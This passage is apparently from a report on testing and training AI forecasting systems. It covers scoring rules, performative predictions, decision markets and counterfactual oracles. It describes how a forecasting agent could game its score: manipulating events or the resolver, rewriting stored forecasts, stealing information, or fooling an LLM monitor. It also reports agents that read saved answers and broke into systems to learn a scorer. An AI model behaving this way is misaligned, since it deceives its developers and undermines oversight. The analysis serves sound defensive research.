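| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 5.0% | −3.3% |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| Average | 14.8% | | 10.7% |

Qian and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that agents consistently outperform buying and holding. An agent beat buying and holding on three of the four assets, but only if the best agent for each asset is picked after the results are known. The combination of design and model with the best average over all four assets, shown in the last column, earned less than holding them. One design, HedgeFundAgent, made exactly the same return with all five language models, so the choice of model evidently had no effect on its trades.

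Qian and colleagues report that an earlier arena, DeepFund, ran for only 24 days on five US shares. Newer runs are still short. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that traded Tesla shares and Bitcoin in Agent Market Arena from May 2026. Its ranking on the two assets reversed between early June and early July, and its developers warn against drawing conclusions from any single snapshot.

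Running more agents doesn't make up for a short test. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded real money for 21 days in early 2026. All of them traded the same 12 cryptocurrency tokens, so one bad day could hurt thousands of agents at once. The study therefore groups its data by day when it estimates uncertainty.

Backtests are often short too. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) found a median test window of 12 months in 75 papers on LLM trading. But a backtest can easily be extended to cover more years, while an arena can only add years as they pass. Even a profitable strategy can need about 11 years of new data, as in an earlier example, and its developer would have replaced the model long before then.

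### Why nobody can repeat a live run

A developer who releases a model in December can't enter it in a test that ran in August. Replaying August's prices and news would turn the test into a backtest, with the leaks described earlier. Entering the model in the next live test avoids those leaks, but the questions or the market will be different, so a higher score may reflect only an easier period.

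The cleanest way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both on the same new events. This costs more, and the old model has to remain available. Metaculus keeps its own bots unchanged for a whole season but lets other entrants update theirs, so one bot's score can combine results from several versions.

ForecastBench instead adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gives 70% to an event that happens and a forecaster gives 80%, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, where lower is better. The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017.

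This makes different sets of questions more comparable, but the mix of questions still affects the score. Dominus found that the average entry did better relative to the market on questions where the market was uncertain, although correcting for the mix made almost no difference for the superforecasters. Converting adjusted scores to the 0–100 index caused a larger problem. The conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, so the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August even though their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.

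Researchers can repeat events in a simulated world. Astral Codex Ten describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can restart the game from a saved position as often as they like, to observe the whole range of outcomes and change one thing at a time. It is unclear how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to forecasting real events.

### Market prices in place of outcomes

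A developer who can't wait for an outcome can reward a forecast for being close to a market price. Levy, discussed in the previous section, used current prices, which contain no information from after the forecast, but a later price contains some. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus measured a Brier score of 0.0843 for the price shown to forecasters and 0.0767 for the price ten days later. A reward based on the later price therefore arrives within days and includes some new information, though most of the market's error remains.

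Like a reward based on current prices, this reward discourages a policy from disagreeing with the market unless the price soon moves toward the policy's forecast. On the 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters disagreed with the market and were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with the market's 0.100. Since prices often move little in ten days, a policy could also get most of the reward by copying the current price.

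### Short questions in place of long ones

Another option is to test a system on questions that resolve within weeks and assume that its skill extends to longer-term ones. Research on human forecasters offers some support for this assumption. Hindustan Times reports that Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

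Nobody has tested AI systems rigorously over several years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, believes human judgement still has an advantage over longer periods.

Training can also make a model good at short-term forecasts but not long-term ones. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model whose developer rewarded it using real outcomes for questions that resolved within a month, and an automated judge's immediate grades for longer questions. The model's short-term forecasts are excellent, but its three-month forecasts are polished and wrong. Tests on short questions wouldn't reveal this, because the developer trained the model on a different score for long ones.

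### Predicting one's own later predictions

Arun proposes replacing one long forecast with a chain of short ones. At each step the model predicts what it will predict at the next step, and only the last prediction is about the event itself. The table shows these steps for Arun's example of an election on 7 November, with invented probabilities.

| Date | What the model predicts | Answer | What actually follows | Squared error |
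|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | Its October answer | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | Whether the candidate wins | 0.70 | 1 (she wins) | 0.09 |

The model is rewarded for its August answer after one month instead of three. If its later answers are honest, an honest answer is also its best strategy in August. Suppose that in September the model expects new polls to move its October forecast to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. Under the Brier score, its best September answer is the average, 0.6, which is also the probability that the candidate wins. The same reasoning applies to the August answer.

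The chain also reduces noise in the target. In this example, the September answer's target is either 0.8 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.04. If the target were the election result, 1 or 0, the variance would be 0.24.

Arun compares the proposal with temporal difference learning, an established training method that moves each estimate towards the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

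With a learning rate α of 0.1, the August estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.595. Arun's main purpose, though, is to get a model to try hard on questions that take a long time to resolve, when that model already forecasts well but responds only to quick rewards.

A bias can grow along the chain. Suppose the model gains slightly from optimistic answers, so at each step it adds 0.05 to the answer it expects next. If the honest probability is 0.60, the October answer is 0.65, the September answer 0.70 and the August answer 0.75. Only the October answer is compared with the real result. August's target is September's answer, which is itself 0.10 too high. Arun expects training to correct the bias because each answer misses its target, but the correction has to pass back from October to September and then to August.

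That final comparison is essential because a model that always answers 50% makes no error on any interim step and loses points only at the end. If the final reward is missing, or the model doesn't predict that it will come, nothing discourages this. On a question that resolves in 50 years, the model would be rewarded for decades only for being consistent with its own forecasts. Shorter chains that reach an outcome could train it in the meantime, but they would again substitute short questions for long ones.

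Arun's post reports no experiment. One reader suggested training on events after a model's training cutoff whose outcomes are already known. That removes the wait, but brings back the leaks in search results and question selection described earlier.

Arun also warns against using these forecasts to reward another system. Suppose a developer trains an AI system with rewards based on a forecast of whether next year's audit will find it misaligned. The forecaster is then an LLM judge that gives its verdict before the outcome is known, and the system can raise its score by learning what sways the forecaster. The audit may eventually show that the forecast was wrong, but only after the developer has used it to reward the system for a year.

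## Can a system still game a score that depends on the future?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities, but only if the goal is a good average score and the forecaster can't affect the event. The first condition fails in a contest with a single prize, and the second fails when people act on the forecast. An AI system that can also spend money, publish text or edit files has more ways to raise its score.

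### Contests with one prize

Suppose ten forecasters enter a contest about one event, and the best Brier score wins, with ties settled by a random draw. All ten believe the event has a 60% chance of happening, and nine of them report 0.60. The tenth can also report 0.60 and tie with them, or report a slightly higher or lower probability.

| Tenth forecaster's report | When it wins | Chance of winning |
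|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | If the draw favours it | 10% |
| 0.61 | Whenever the event happens | 60% |
| 0.59 | Whenever the event doesn't happen | 40% |

Exaggerating slightly makes a forecaster six times as likely to win as reporting honestly would. The other nine can work this out too. In one stable arrangement, six forecasters report 1 and four report 0, although all ten believe the probability is 60%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and none can do better by changing only its own report.

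*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained that he had modelled both the games and the entries his rivals were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which carried the prizes.

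An organiser who only averages the reports may not lose much, since the six ones and four zeros still average 0.60. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which averaging gamed forecasts works better than averaging honest ones, although more advanced methods of combining forecasts can benefit from honest reports. An organiser who wants to find the best forecaster has a bigger problem, because the winner may just have guessed the right side.

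The simplest remedy is to reward each forecaster for its own score. This is easy in training, where a reward is only a number in a program, but a contest has to have a winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest without randomness cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

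They therefore propose a lottery called ELF, in which each of *n* forecasters has this chance of winning:

chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score here is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecaster can't change the others' average score, so its chance of winning is highest when it maximises its own expected score. In the example, the tenth forecaster has a 10% chance if it reports 0.60 and an 8.4% chance if it reports 1.

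If the lottery divided each score by the total instead of subtracting the average, forecasters would gain by leaning towards the less likely outcome, because the total differs between outcomes.

The disadvantage of ELF is that the best forecaster often loses. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among ten wins at most 20% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but this can take a huge number of events. A forecaster whose Brier score is 0.01 better than that of nine equal rivals wins 10.10% of the lotteries, while each rival wins 9.99%. That forecaster would need about 650,000 events for its expected lead over any one rival to reach two standard deviations. An ordinary ranking would need about 1,600,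 if the variation between forecasters is the same as in the previous section.

I-ELF also assumes that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which is false for questions about the same election. An AI leaderboard should probably ask many questions and publish every system's average score instead, since the penalty for exaggerating adds up over many questions.

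### Forecasts that change the event

The assumption that a forecaster can't affect the event being forecast is almost as old as scoring rules. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states it explicitly.

Published forecasts can break this assumption. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and worried depositors withdraw their money when the forecast is high. If the system reports *p*, the probability of failure becomes 0.3 + 0.6*p*. Only one report matches the probability it produces, because p = 0.3 + 0.6p has the single solution 0.75. The expected Brier score is

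(0.3 + 0.6p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.6p)p² = 0.3 − 0.2p²

Lower is better, and this keeps falling until *p* reaches 1.

| Report | Probability it produces | Squared error of the report | Uncertainty of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty column shows the score that even a perfectly accurate report would get. A forecaster normally can't change it, but here the system can accept a small error in its report to make the event more predictable. As a result, its forecast is wrong by ten percentage points and the bank is more likely to fail than after an honest report.

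Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) takes the term from Perdomo and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of good prediction. A performatively optimal prediction gets the best expected score once its influence is included. A performatively stable prediction is the best response to the situation it creates. In the bank example, the optimal prediction is 1 and the stable prediction is 0.75.

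A stable probability forecast is also an honest one, meaning that it matches the probabilities that result from making it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not honest, whichever strictly proper scoring rule the developer uses. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 0.138 away. These figures are for a perfect optimiser in invented situations, so they aren't estimates of how far a real system would stray.

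An honest forecast can also do harm. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and three forecasts match the probabilities they produce: 10%, 60% and 90%. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better). A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.054, better than any of the honest forecasts.

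For yes-or-no events, a developer can choose a scoring rule that guarantees as little dishonesty as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues' rule makes accuracy exponentially more important as the probability rises. In the first bank example, a version of this rule that kept the report within 0.7 percentage points of the truth would count a small error near 67% about 1,200 times as much as the same error near 50%. A model trained on this score might learn very little about events near 50%. Every scoring rule that offers this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and no scoring rule can offer it for events with three or more outcomes.

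*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simpler class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this work covers only yes-or-no events and particular forms of influence.

Another approach is to change how the system learns, so that it gets no credit for moving the probability and has no incentive to do so. At each round, the training program treats the latest probability as fixed and finds the best report for it. If the first report in the bank example is 0.50, the probability becomes 0.60, so the next report is 0.60. The following reports are 0.66 and 0.696, and they continue to approach 0.75. But this method takes many rounds of similar events, and the starting point can decide the result. In the newspaper example, reports end at 10% if they start just below 60% and at 90% if they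 start just above it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prices in a prediction market stay close to an honest forecast if each trader has little weight. A thousand copies of one AI model might not meet that condition, because they could all trade alike and move the price together.

The incentive arises when a developer publishes a system's forecasts and then trains the system on how they turned out. It is absent when nobody reads the forecast before the event, or when the event is already over, as in most of the training studies described earlier.

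### Forecasts that decide what happens

Some organisations use forecasts to decide what to do. A market that supplies such forecasts is called a decision market. Oesterheld and colleagues summarise work by Othman and Sandholm showing that a proper scoring rule can reward false forecasts in this setting.

Suppose a company will fund whichever of two projects gets the higher forecast of success. The forecaster believes that project A has a 55% chance and project B has a 10% chance. If it reports those probabilities, the company funds A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company funds B, and the expected score is 0.09. The forecaster gains by steering the company towards a project that will probably fail, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's outcome. The company never tries A, so it doesn't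 discover that the forecast for A was false.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the established solution, which is to choose at random, with a higher chance for options with better forecasts. The company might fund the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It also divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice it made, so a score on the less likely project is multiplied by 20. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of its expected scores on A and B. Reporting 5% for A would make that total worse by 0.25.

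To get honest forecasts, the company sometimes funds a project that it expects to fail. In this example, doing so lowers the company's chance of success from 55% to 52.75%. That may be acceptable for small investments, but a hospital could hardly give one in twenty patients the treatment it believes is worse.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests another method for choosing research projects. The organisation funds the recommended project and one picked at random, then rewards the system according to how much better its recommendation turned out than the random one. This requires enough money for two projects and a fair way of comparing them.

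### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly concerned with a much more powerful AI that might manipulate people through its answers. They call a system that only answers questions an oracle, and they proposed a counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, a program hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the answer automatically. They call this an erasure. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. Because the system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best strategy is to predict what would happen in that case.

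Readers therefore get an honest forecast, but for a situation in which nobody has read it. In the bank example, suppose the probability of failure is 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast. The oracle reports 0.3, depositors read it, and the probability rises to 0.48.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody read.

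People need this kind of forecast for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that people can prevent from coming true by acting on them. A city that asks about flooding, for example, wants to know what will happen if it doesn't repair its flood defences.

Training with this design takes many questions, because the system learns only from erased answers. If the program erases 1% of answers, collecting 5,120 outcomes, the number used in *Future-as-Label*, would take 512,000 questions. Users also have to do without the erased answers. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

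The scoring program must also be able to determine the outcome after an erasure. For example, someone has to test a medical treatment to find out whether it works, even though nobody saw the forecast. And the system must not be able to manipulate the scoring program. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users would then lose no real answers, but the forecasts would presumably depend on that model's accuracy.

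### Causing the outcome

A forecaster can also act directly to change an event. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen might encourage terrorism. A company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed might encourage sabotage. An employee who gives the launch a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better, so the employee does better if the launch fails.

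Shi and colleagues look for scoring methods under which a forecaster never gains from an outcome that hurts the organisation. In this example, the company could set each forecaster's score to minus their Brier score, plus one point if the launch succeeds. The employee would then score −0.01 if the launch fails and 0.19 if it succeeds. The extra point doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best strategy, and the point is large enough that no forecaster would prefer a failure.

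But the company has to pay the bonus to everyone. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of this protection grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. The cost matters less in training, where rewards aren't money. But in training the bonus also rewards an agent for making the launch succeed by any available means, such as hiding a defect.

People have already decided the outcome of bets about their own behaviour. In October 2025, people bet on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would mention in a call with investors. Its chief executive ended the call by reading out a list of those words.

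A developer testing an agent that can post online or contact people should avoid questions that one person can settle in a few seconds. The agent would find it much harder to influence a national election or a month's rainfall. Limiting the agent's money and access to the outside world also helps, though the test is then less informative about how the agent will behave with more freedom.

### Influencing the resolver or the record

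Changing the official answer may be easier than changing the event. Polymarket refers disputed questions to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. In March 2025, voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries hadn't signed one. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

A resolver can also produce a disputed answer without manipulation. A few months later, the same system had to decide whether President Zelensky had worn a suit. The voters said no, although several news outlets had called his outfit at a NATO summit a suit. To do well on such questions, a forecaster has to predict the resolver's interpretation as well as the event.

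An agent that can publish text could also interfere with an LLM resolver that searches the news, by posting a false report that the resolver might find and believe. The agent's writing would then affect its score again, even though the resolver never sees the forecast. To prevent this, a developer can name the deciding source before the event, choose one that the agent can't edit, and have a person check a random sample of outcomes. Relying on a single source excludes many interesting questions, and the checks take time.

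A system with access to the stored forecasts could also rewrite them after the event. The developer can make such changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the forecasts beforehand. The hash is a short code calculated from the forecasts, and changing even one of them would produce a different code. It doesn't reveal the forecasts, so nobody can act on them. But someone could publish hashes of ten different sets of forecasts and later reveal only the best set. To prevent this, the organiser has to limit each entrant to one set or require entrants to reveal them all.

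### Good forecasts from bad methods

The Brier score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so it rewards stolen information as much as careful research. Suppose the public evidence gives a company a 50% chance of meeting its profit target. An honest forecaster who has read that evidence expects a Brier score of 0.25. An agent that breaks into the company's email and reads the unpublished results can get close to zero, the best possible score.

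A developer therefore has to restrict the agent's methods separately, by limiting which systems it can reach and recording what it does. Programs can block forbidden connections, but deciding whether an unusual action was acceptable often takes judgement. If a language model reads the records and its verdict affects the reward, the agent can learn to satisfy that model, as policies do with other LLM judges. The agent has less incentive to fool the model if the verdict is used only to stop a run for human inspection.

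### Choosing which questions count

A proper scoring rule encourages honest answers but doesn't control which questions a forecaster answers. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are about events with a 95% chance and the other 50 are toss-ups. A forecaster that knows these probabilities and answers everything expects an average Brier score of about 0.149. Skipping the toss-ups improves the expected average to 0.0475 without any improvement in skill.

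Possible remedies are to require an answer to every question or to fill in skipped questions with a standard forecast, such as the market price at the time. Skipping the toss-ups in this example then gains nothing if the market also puts them at 50%. But a forecaster that is less accurate than the market still improves its score by skipping, and one that skips almost everything gets nearly the same score as the market. Subtracting the market's score on each question, as ForecastBench does, avoids crediting the forecaster for the market's accuracy.

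Timing can distort a forecaster's score even when it answers every question. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen by the end of the year, and 30 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions have resolved, all as yes, because a no can't be confirmed until the year ends. A system that gives every event a 90% chance then has a Brier score of 0.01. At the end of the year, its score is 0.57, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got with 50% on every question. An organiser can avoid this by waiting to score a group of questions until all of them have reached their deadlines, though this delays the result.

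A forecaster can also gain by answering late, when more is known. The organiser should therefore have every system answer a given question at the same time, or compare forecasts made on the same date.

### What AI systems have actually done

Only some of these problems have been observed directly in language models. The clearest case of avoiding hard questions is a model trained by Chandak and colleagues, which often answered "Unknown" until they changed the reward. Models have also learned to exaggerate their forecasts, but this happened because of how GRPO rescales rewards. Landgraf, who modelled his rivals in order to win, is a human example, and the argument that an AI system would gain an advantage in the same kind of contest is mathematical.

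The results on performative forecasts and decision markets are also mathematical, apart from simulations and the small network that predicted company profits. None of the forecasting studies described earlier reports a language model that changed an event to make its forecast come true. This is weak reassurance, because in most of those studies the events were already over.

There is more evidence of AI systems interfering with tests whose answers already exist. The contract-reviewing agent that Wahi described passed every case by reading saved answers. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. In a prospective test there are no answers to steal, but an agent may still be able to reach the program that calculates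 its score, the file that holds its forecasts and the sources the resolver will read.
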